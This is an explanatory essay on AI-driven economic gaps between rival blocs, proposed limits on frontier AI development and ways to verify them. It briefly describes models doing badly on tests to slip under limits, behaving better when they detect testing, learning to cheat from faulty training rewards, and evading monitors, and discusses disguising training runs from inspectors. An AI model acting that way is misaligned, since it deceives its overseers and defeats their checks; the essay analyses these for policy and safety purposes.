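The leader can pull away even when λ is negative. Better AI leads to wider use, and wider use produces data and experience that make the AI better. If this loop is stronger than the follower's ability to catch up, the gap grows. A shortage of chips and power stations can interrupt the loop by limiting how much AI the leader runs. But a richer leader can buy more hardware, and the income from running more AI pays for still more.

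Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model about 4,000 times, with each run covering 20 years. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before it began to fade, and other capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. Sytsma separately counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which would require the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

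The gap reached a hundredfold in about 51 percent of the runs. In about another 28 percent, the model was unstable, but the gap stayed below that level and the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. In the remaining 21 percent, the model was stable, so the early lead faded. A longer head start hardly changed how often the follower caught up, but it made extreme gaps more common. When capital adjusted quickly, 46 percent of runs reached a hundredfold gap after a three-month head start, compared with 62 percent after a two-year head start.

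Self-improving AI was present in 1,942 (96 percent) of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. The loop between income and hardware accounted for 80 of the remaining 82 runs, and the loop between use and quality accounted for the other 2. The gap took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold with self-improvement, and longer with the other causes.

The 51 percent depends heavily on the range that Sytsma chose for λ, so it is not a forecast. The range was −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the draws were positive. Roughly 78 percent of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 or 6 percent of the runs where λ was negative. The upper limit has no historical precedent and rests partly on an assumption that a quarter of the leader's gain from automating its research would survive copying. A narrower range would have produced far fewer cases of dominance, so the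 more useful result is that the outcome depends strongly on whether AI keeps speeding up its own improvement.

Sytsma then reran the extreme cases to see whether the follower could have prevented them by acting once the leader was five times as rich. Under a strategy of denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains and slows its research. Under containment, it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases. The follower prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years in these shares of cases:

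| Was self-improving AI present? | Strategy | Weak effort | Medium effort | Strong effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Denial | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Yes | Containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| No | Denial | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| No | Containment | 10% | 15% | 19% |

Acting earlier helped most against self-improving AI. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of those cases if it began while the gap was still small, but its success rate fell quickly as the gap grew. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That conclusion fits the cases with self-improvement better than those without it. In the latter, a moderate delay made strong denial only slightly less effective, and even at a fivefold gap it worked three times as often as weak denial. Those figures come from only about 80 runs, however.

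B might not be able to carry out a policy of denial. To restrict A's chips, B has to control something A needs to make them and be willing to use that control while A is only slightly ahead and the danger still looks uncertain.

Sytsma's results also assume that AI can replace human workers completely and that it stays under its owners' control, with no misalignment or misuse. If a misaligned system ran A's economy, B would face the same widening gap, but A's own people might be left behind too. B could not count on a trade deal with A's government, since that government might no longer control the economy.

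### Defending against a bloc a hundred times as rich

Sytsma doesn't claim that a richer bloc could force its will on a poorer one. Whether it could depends partly on how the extra wealth affects the offense-defense balance.

Suppose the balance is still 3 and B spends 5 percent of its output on defense. The share of its own output that A would need to break through is:

A's share = 3 × 5% ÷ (A's output ÷ B's output)

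Using the outputs from the growth example:

| Year | A's output ÷ B's output | Share of A's output needed to overcome B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 10% |
| 10 | 2 | 7.5% |
| 18 | 6 | 2.5% |
| 19.8 | 51 | 0.3% |

At a hundredfold gap, A could break through with 0.15 percent of its output if B spent 5 percent of its own on defense. Even if B spent its entire output on defense, A would need only 3 percent. For B to be safe while both blocs spent 5 percent, the balance would have to be above 100. A fixed cost advantage that kept the two blocs at peace when they were equals therefore doesn't protect B at a gap this large, even if A's weapons are no better than B's.

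But the real balance may not be a fixed ratio. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that a fixed ratio of 3 implies that if $3 million just defeats $1 million, then $6 million just defeats $2 million. They doubt conflict works that way. A wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can walk around the shorter wall.

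In one model of an invasion, an attacker can strike at a fixed number of points, and only a limited number of troops can fight effectively at each. Suppose there are ten points with room for one attacking division at each, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength to win at a point. A defender with four divisions can place 0.4 of a division at each point. A full attacking division loses 0.8 of its strength getting past them, and the remaining 0.2 breaks through. A defender with five divisions can place half a division at each point, which is enough to stop the attack however many divisions the attacker has.

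Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern for software. If a program has ten flaws and its defenders have found and fixed eight, an attacker with unlimited money can find only the other two. In both models, defense becomes unbeatable once it covers every point of attack. The cost of complete coverage depends on the number of points, not on A's wealth. B's output nearly triples in the growth example, so by year 19 B might be able to afford complete coverage that it could not afford at the start, even though its share of world output has fallen to a few percent.

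This is the best reason to think that hardening could still protect a much poorer bloc, but it applies only where the number of ways to attack is limited and fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defense is unlikely to meet the conditions of their model, though defense against drone swarms might. A bloc with a hundred times B's output would also do far more research, and it could invent a kind of attack that B had not defended against. Leicht compares a country that falls behind in AI to one that kept improving its sailing ships until they met steel-hulled steamers, against which more sailing ships would not have helped.

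Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the rule that the richer country prevails. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't simply impose its will there, because a nuclear attack in return could do enormous damage. B could rely on the same threat without matching A's spending. The threat would fail if A learned to find and destroy B's weapons before B could use them, or to shoot down nearly all of them. Nobody knows whether better technology would make either possible, but A could afford to work on both for decades.

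A might also have little reason to attack. By year 19.8 in the growth example, B's economy is about 2 percent the size of A's, and A grows by that much in a day and a half. The two blocs could remain at peace, as they would in a defense-dominant world, but the peace would depend on A not wanting anything B owns. If A came to want B's land or minerals, or decided that B's nuclear weapons were too dangerous to leave alone, B could not count on a cost advantage of 3 to stop it. Meanwhile, A could decide which AI systems and medicines to sell to B, and at what price.

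## What a limit on development would have to cover

A's advantage over B begins with what A develops at home, whether A gains on B by attack or by growth. Each would therefore want the other to accept a limit on domestic development, but they would first have to agree on what to limit. A developer buys chips, runs experiments to find better methods, trains a model, tests it, and then uses it, often for research on the next model. A limit could apply at any of these steps.

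### Six possible limits

| Limit on | What it would stop | How a developer could get around it | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very large training runs | Use more efficient methods, or move work into stages the rule does not count | Useful models that need large runs |
| Chips | Large projects of any kind, including large numbers of experiments | Hide chips bought before the rule, or spread them over many small sites | Ordinary AI services, which run on the same chips |
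| Research on methods | Discoveries that would make small training runs dangerous | Work in secret with few people and little hardware | Scientific freedom, and discoveries that would make AI cheaper or safer |
| Automated AI research | The loop in which AI speeds up its own development | Keep people in charge on paper, or label the work ordinary programming | Some safety research, which uses the same tools |
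| Measured capability | Any model above a set score, however the developer built it | Make the model do badly on the test | Constant work on new tests, as models outgrow old ones |
| Internal use | A developer's use of its newest model on its own research | Carry on with a slightly older model | Slower research, including research on defenses |

Inspectors can count chips, but the number of chips is only loosely related to how dangerous the resulting system is. A capability score is a better measure of the danger, but a developer can obtain it only after making the model. Limits on methods and on automated research take effect earlier. To enforce them, though, an inspector has to judge what researchers are trying to discover, or how much of the work their AI is doing.

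A rule about which models a company may sell would miss the systems that worry B most. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a response to a proposal from OpenAI, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released data on three unreleased models. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the newest of the three scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index, while the company's best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Anthropic's staff were already using the stronger model, so only a limit on internal use or on some other step before sale would have affected it.

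### The November 2025 draft agreement

One of the strictest proposals combines several of these limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress toward superintelligence until developers could build it safely, possibly for decades. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their limits on training depend on the number of operations in a run:

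- Above 10²⁴ operations, the agreement would ban the run.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would need the coalition's approval and would have to accept monitoring.
- Below 10²², anyone could train a model freely.

The upper limit is low enough to prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models. The limit is deliberately cautious because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and a limit set too high could be disastrous.

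The second limit covers chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. With 16 chips running at half that speed, a group could break the lower training limit of 10²² operations in roughly two weeks, but it would need roughly four years to break the upper limit of 10²⁴. A group that linked many small sites could go faster, but it would have more chips to hide.

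The third limit covers research. Better algorithms would let a training run that stays under 10²⁴ operations produce a much stronger model. The agreement would therefore ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence or helps people evade the agreement's checks. Scher and colleagues want these bans to be narrow, but some useful work would be hard to exempt, because a technique that halves the computation needed to train a medical model would probably do the same for a dangerous one.

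They concede that the plan would give up some benefits of AI, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information, and create openings for authoritarian abuse. It would also need nearly every country to take part. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but let others continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

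They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They also acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that better methods could weaken the agreement, a problem that has grown more serious since they wrote.

### Compute thresholds and the 2026 Claude models

Caputo (2025) explains why compute appealed to regulators. For several years, developers improved their models mainly by training them on more compute, which takes scarce chips and a lot of electricity. A regulator could track those resources to find out who was building a larger model, and use known trends to predict roughly how capable it would be.

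Governments have written training-compute thresholds into law. The EU's AI Act puts extra requirements on certain models, including those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). California and New York use 10²⁶ operations to define the frontier models that their safety laws cover, 机器之心 reports.

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, added that many had used far fewer. A law that relied only on a 10²⁶ threshold would therefore miss some of the world's most capable models. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without crossing that threshold in a single run, even if nothing restricted the speed of its internal research. Since June, Anthropic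 has asked for such laws to lower the threshold to 10²⁵.

The draft agreement's limit works better because it is a hundred times lower than the threshold in the state laws. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall below the state threshold but exceed the draft's limit fiftyfold. But any fixed limit becomes less useful as methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by three quarters each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about three years and four months. A coalition that allowed research on methods to continue would have to keep lowering its limits, which would soon apply to small companies and universities.

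Chips would still be worth limiting. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers also need it to run experiments, generate training data and give models practice. A cap on a developer's total supply of chips would slow all of this work, unlike a cap on the size of one training run.

### Pachocki's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to limit something closer to what a model has learned. In September he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Two months later, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he suggested a measure companies could use to decide when to slow down.

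Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as writing code, and the training process rewards good results. Pachocki's measure covers only the first stage. Developers take text the model has not seen and check how much probability it gave to each word that actually came next:

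loss = −average of log(probability given to the correct word)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the correct word a probability of 25 percent, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. At 50 percent, its perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki argues that most of modern AI's ability comes from training a good predictor, and that later techniques mainly put this ability to use.

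He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a specific milestone. Perplexity sums up broad ability in one number, reaches a ceiling more slowly than most tests, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It may also indicate abilities that nobody has tested yet.

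OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity for 13 of its models, measured on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this figure had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025. It was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. An improvement of that size would have taken about 16 months at the old rate of 0.022 a year, but takes about two at the new rate of 0.156. If the new rate continues, even a limit set at a slightly lower log perplexity than that of OpenAI's best current model would start to bind within a few months.

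A limit like this would have done much less in earlier years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the data show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. During that time, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that it used only a small amount of text in the measurement.

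### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as the basis for a limit. The first is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. These are the comparisons that 机器之心 reproduces from Kaplan's post, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index:

| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
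|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different text, so only models from the same company can be compared. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. The three Claude models have the same loss, so no loss limit could have separated them. This objection is convincing, and Pachocki himself lists progress outside pretraining as a difficulty.

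The second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Some changes to training raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model, and customers don't pay for low loss. A company that wanted a lower score for overall capability would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and Kaplan thinks auditors would be more likely to catch the lie.

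*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of a way around a perplexity limit. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but they might have to read the training methods and data to find subtler ones. Some cases would be open to dispute, such as when a company had a good technical reason to stop training its models to predict one word at a time.

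The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments. If one rewards cheating by mistake, heavy training teaches the model to cheat, and the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also compared four models that went through reinforcement learning at about the same time. In an automated check for misaligned behavior, where lower is better, Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest pretraining, 2.67.

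This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the first objection. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognizing that it was being tested, so it may only have behaved better during the test. And the comparison is between stronger and weaker pretraining, so it does not show the effect of more reinforcement learning on the same base. Stronger pretraining also leaves people less to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI systems doing the monitoring to improve too.

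Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing if a reasonable third party judged compliance. But they worry that a company may already be able to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone, and that this system could then help build more capable ones despite the limit. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitors, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks the share of development work done by AI, and progress in monitoring it, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance scores.

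### Calls to slow down from inside the companies

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about the measure, but in July 2026 both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement asking for the ability to slow down. Its 1,386 signatories are all employees of frontier AI companies and include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Google DeepMind. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that AI research may soon be automated and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for a coordinated slowdown don't exist yet. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

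The statement does not ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably helped it attract so many senior people. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, called for coordination to slow the race. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to do it before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote that the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

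In January, Amodei thought it was basically impossible to slow AI down because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026). His position had changed by September, when he proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones as far as both sides could check compliance, while the United States kept its controls on chip exports.

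He does not think a slowdown would have helped in 2023. Models at the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models do show these problems, and he believes an extra year or two of study before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into five principles for legislation:

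1. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. They would have to accept testing and audits.
3. They would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Companies would pace the frontier as a whole.

Under the fourth principle, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it internally for AI research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which it may lengthen. The company also postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

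A wait like this has a modest effect because the company keeps working with its previous model. If a new model would make research 20 percent faster, the company loses about 12 days of progress during a 60-day wait. If the new model would double the speed, it loses 60 days. The rule therefore holds a company back more when its models are improving quickly, which is when slowing it down is most useful. Even so, the total delay may be short. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the rule to a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*. In that model, superintelligence arrived about four months later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. Neither delay is close to the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, though his fifth principle might add more.

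Amodei rejects stopping AI development entirely because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) disagrees mainly with the third reason. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so only an international agreement could provide the time. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without falling behind. In *Dario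 Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects even more strongly, comparing the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

The dispute is largely about how long it will take to learn to align very capable systems. If a year or two is enough, the democracies might slow down without losing their lead. If it takes ten years, a lead of a few months hardly matters. Nobody has solved the problem yet, so there is little evidence for either estimate.

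### Plan A and the overhang

Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang of unused methods, hardware or models. A company that moves its chips from capabilities research to safety work can move them back, and one that delays using a model can still use it later.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is the clearest example because it deliberately lets hardware grow. The United States and China would agree to pause software progress from about 2030, just before an intelligence explosion (very rapid recursive self-improvement). Companies could still look for new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Developers would get more capable models by running approved methods on more compute.

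Tom Davidson raises the main objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under the plan, the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast:

increase in speed = 5^(number of tenfold increases in compute)

A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so an explosion that began in 2033 would go 25 times as fast. One that began in 2040, after four tenfold increases, would go about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The 2040 figure extends the rule far beyond anything people have observed, and some experiments may take time however many chips are available. Even two weeks would leave B very little time to react.

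The stock of unused methods would make this worse, because a country that broke the agreement could start using every banned algorithm at once. More countries and companies would also own enough hardware to try. If A feared that someone else was about to break the agreement, it would have a reason to go first. Plan A therefore relies on a threat to destroy the data centers of anyone who cheats, and Davidson doubts that governments would carry it out.

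An overhang can still be worth accepting. Larsen and colleagues argue that it does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained first. If Plan A lasted three years and then collapsed, people would have three more years to prepare but about 50 fewer weeks to react to the explosion itself. The trade looks good if researchers can learn what they need from existing models, but bad if the most important problems appear only in the last few generations, because people would have days to study systems they might otherwise have studied for months.

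Davidson also thinks that how much risk the plan adds depends on how dangerous the world would be without it. If an intelligence explosion was already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it faster would add little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, the extra hardware could create a danger that didn't exist before.

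His alternative is to limit hardware first. Governments would ban new data centers and chip factories, and developers would improve their software slowly. If the agreement broke down, nobody would have a huge stock of new chips to race with.

This has two serious drawbacks. Developers with plenty of compute can build large models that reason in words people can read, but with less compute they may turn sooner to "neuralese", in which a model reasons in its internal numbers and is much harder for people to follow. Software also leaks more easily than hardware, and a secret project could immediately use a better algorithm it stole. Developers could reduce the risk of theft with better security, or by favoring methods that work only on a very large scale or on specially designed chips.

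Davidson is unsure which approach is safer but leans toward limiting hardware first because that choice is easier to reverse. A coalition that later wanted more compute could build it, though slowly, whereas reducing compute would require persuading companies and governments to destroy enormously valuable data centers and factories.

Davidson is also concerned that Plan A would help China. Before the deal, the United States would have about 80 percent of the world's compute and China about 8 percent. By 2040 their shares would be 35 and 20 percent, and publishing all new algorithms would remove most of the American advantage in methods. If the deal then failed, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race. Davidson is still sympathetic to the plan overall, and thinks it would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance.

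### How much restraint a defended world needs

If B's only worry were attack, A might not have to stop. It might be enough for A to advance at a pace that B's defenses could match. Suppose B gets tools as good as A's after four months and needs six more to install the defenses they make possible. B is then always defending with protection that is ten months out of date. When time horizons double every 3.6 months, A's systems improve about sevenfold in that time. If B's defenses have enough margin to withstand a threefold improvement, the doubling time has to be longer:

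shortest safe doubling time = B's delay ÷ log₂(B's margin) = 10 ÷ 1.58 ≈ 6.3 months

Investing in faster repairs would let both blocs accept a looser limit on AI. For example, if B learned to install new defenses in three months instead of six, its total delay would be seven months, and A could double its horizon every 4.4 months. But time horizons are a poor measure of the ability to attack, which can jump from one model to the next, as it did on Zero Energy. B would need a much larger margin than this formula implies, and it could not be sure how much larger.

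A limit on leads would address growth as well as attack. The blocs could agree, for example, that neither would get more than three months ahead. A bloc that reached the limit would have to wait or share what it knew. Waiting is safer, since sharing would give dangerous capabilities to more people, but the leader would have to give up an advantage that its rival may not have earned. Giving up a lead is also close to the opposite of what many American advocates of slowing down want. Amodei would keep the export controls that help preserve the lead over China, and Davidson wants versions of Plan A that do more to preserve the present balance.

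Keeping the blocs level does nothing about misalignment. A and B could stay within three months of each other and both build systems they could not control. The right pace for avoiding this danger depends on how quickly people learn to understand and monitor their own systems, however strong B's defenses are. Scher and colleagues call for a halt because they think learning to do this will take far longer than building superintelligence.

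Pachocki's proposal could turn out almost as strict. If developers promise to stay below a limit until they reach a milestone in monitoring, and that takes ten years, they will have stopped lowering pretraining loss for that long. If the milestone is easy, they may hardly slow down.

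## How compliance could be checked inside another country

B would gain little from any of these limits if A could break them in secret. B's satellites can photograph a data center in A, but they can't show whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. To find that out, B needs people or instruments inside A's defended territory, and A built its defenses to keep foreigners out.

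### The inspection dilemma

An inspection thorough enough to catch a violation will usually reveal things that A has good reason to protect. An inspector who reads the code for a training run can see whether the run breaks the rules, but can also take A's best methods home, where they would help B's companies and any secret project in B. Every inspector's login is another way into A's network. A monitoring device from B, installed next to A's most valuable chips, might contain a flaw that B planted.

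Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed possible checks, assuming that the cheat would be a government ready to spend billions of dollars on deceiving inspectors. In some of the futures they consider, a country's AI code is as sensitive as the location of its nuclear weapons. They point out that access can make up for missing technology, so inspectors who may read everything could start work without new inventions. If A wants to show inspectors less, both blocs have to wait for tools that can check one fact, such as whether a run exceeded the limit, without revealing anything else.

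Governments and companies have often preferred secrecy to inspection. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, aerial photographs, seismographs and spying. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against a system for checking compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. That treaty still has no formal verification, and countries have notoriously violated it, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes.

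AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read, but not change, the staff's messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. The article argues that the companies would lose little from this exposure, since their employees already change jobs, publish research and post breakthroughs on Slack, and foreign spies can steal much of the rest.

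This argument suits the bloc that is behind. A could lose its nine-month lead, and that lead would probably be shorter if A's secrets leaked as easily as the article assumes. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report also suggest that at least one company thinks it still has secrets to protect.

### Finding the chips

Most proposals start with hardware because, as the United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) points out, authorities can withhold chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory used with them, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and check that it arrived at a monitored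 data center.

The chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, though knowing who owns a chip doesn't always show which building it is in. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. The AI Futures Project, whose Plan A depends on such a search, thinks governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips (*Introducing Plan A*). The discussion under a follow-up post, *additional research for plan a*, quotes the project's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The project's members disagreed about this estimate and remain very unsure.

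Even the low end of that range, 0.1 percent of today's 20.2 million chips, is about 20,000 chips. If those were H100s running at half speed, they would exceed the 10²⁴ limit in the 2025 draft agreement in about 28 hours.

Ten thousand H100s would be hard to hide in one place, because they draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on the size of building that would house them. One program for spotting data centers in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and none of those below. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden sites will be the first check to fail.

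Electricity use can reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines hidden groups of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft agreement would leave unregistered. With cooling, each group would use about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Utilities already find loads like this. British Columbia's power company compared the electricity entering parts of its network with the amount recorded by customers' meters, and cut theft, much of it by hidden cannabis farms, by more than 80 percent.

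A careful cheat would put the chips inside a business that already uses at least five times as much power. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough. Inspectors would have to visit some of them at random, and if they never overlook a hidden group at a site they visit, their chance of finding at least one is:

chance = 1 − (1 − share of sites visited)^(number of hidden groups)

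The draft agreement's low limit makes it more cautious but also much harder to check. To train a model with 10²⁶ operations in two years, a cheat would need about 131 groups, and inspectors would need to make about 2,650 visits a year to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. For 10²⁵ operations, the cheat would need only 13 groups, and inspectors would need to make about 24,000 visits a year, somewhat fewer than the US workplace safety agency makes. At the agreement's limit of 10²⁴, two groups would be enough, and by the same formula inspectors would need to make about 91,000 visits a year.

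Parshall also assumes accurate electricity records. A's government could falsify the records for its own secret project, so this method would help A catch a private developer breaking the rules more than it would help B catch A.

### Checking what known chips do

After inspectors have found a data center, they still need to learn what its chips are doing. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this pattern. In simulations, the meter detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs. The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each cycle. This hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute samples,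 but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also made training use 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute.

This result is encouraging because Scher and Thiergart had thought a cheat might fool such measurements by making training about 20 percent slower. But the result comes from simulated data, and other machines with a similar rhythm can set off false alarms. The meter might also miss much of reinforcement learning, in which chips spend a lot of time running the model to produce practice answers.

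Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer written questions send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without reading any code, so A would reveal little. However, slow links would also hinder permitted work with video, and developers might learn to train over them.

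Where an agreement allows some training, a developer could keep a record of each run, including its data, its code and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors would pick segments at random, repeat them and compare the results. If 1 percent of the segments were false, checking 300 would expose at least one about 95 percent of the time:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The hard part is finding a data center that both sides trust to repeat the work without leaking the model. Inspectors also have to account for all the remaining chip time. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ operations might use 1.5 × 10²⁵. A cheat could pass off secret work as these repeated calculations.

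A more ambitious plan would place a second, secure processor beside each AI chip, in a sealed case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could record the chip's work or block forbidden jobs. A server could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometers of the server.

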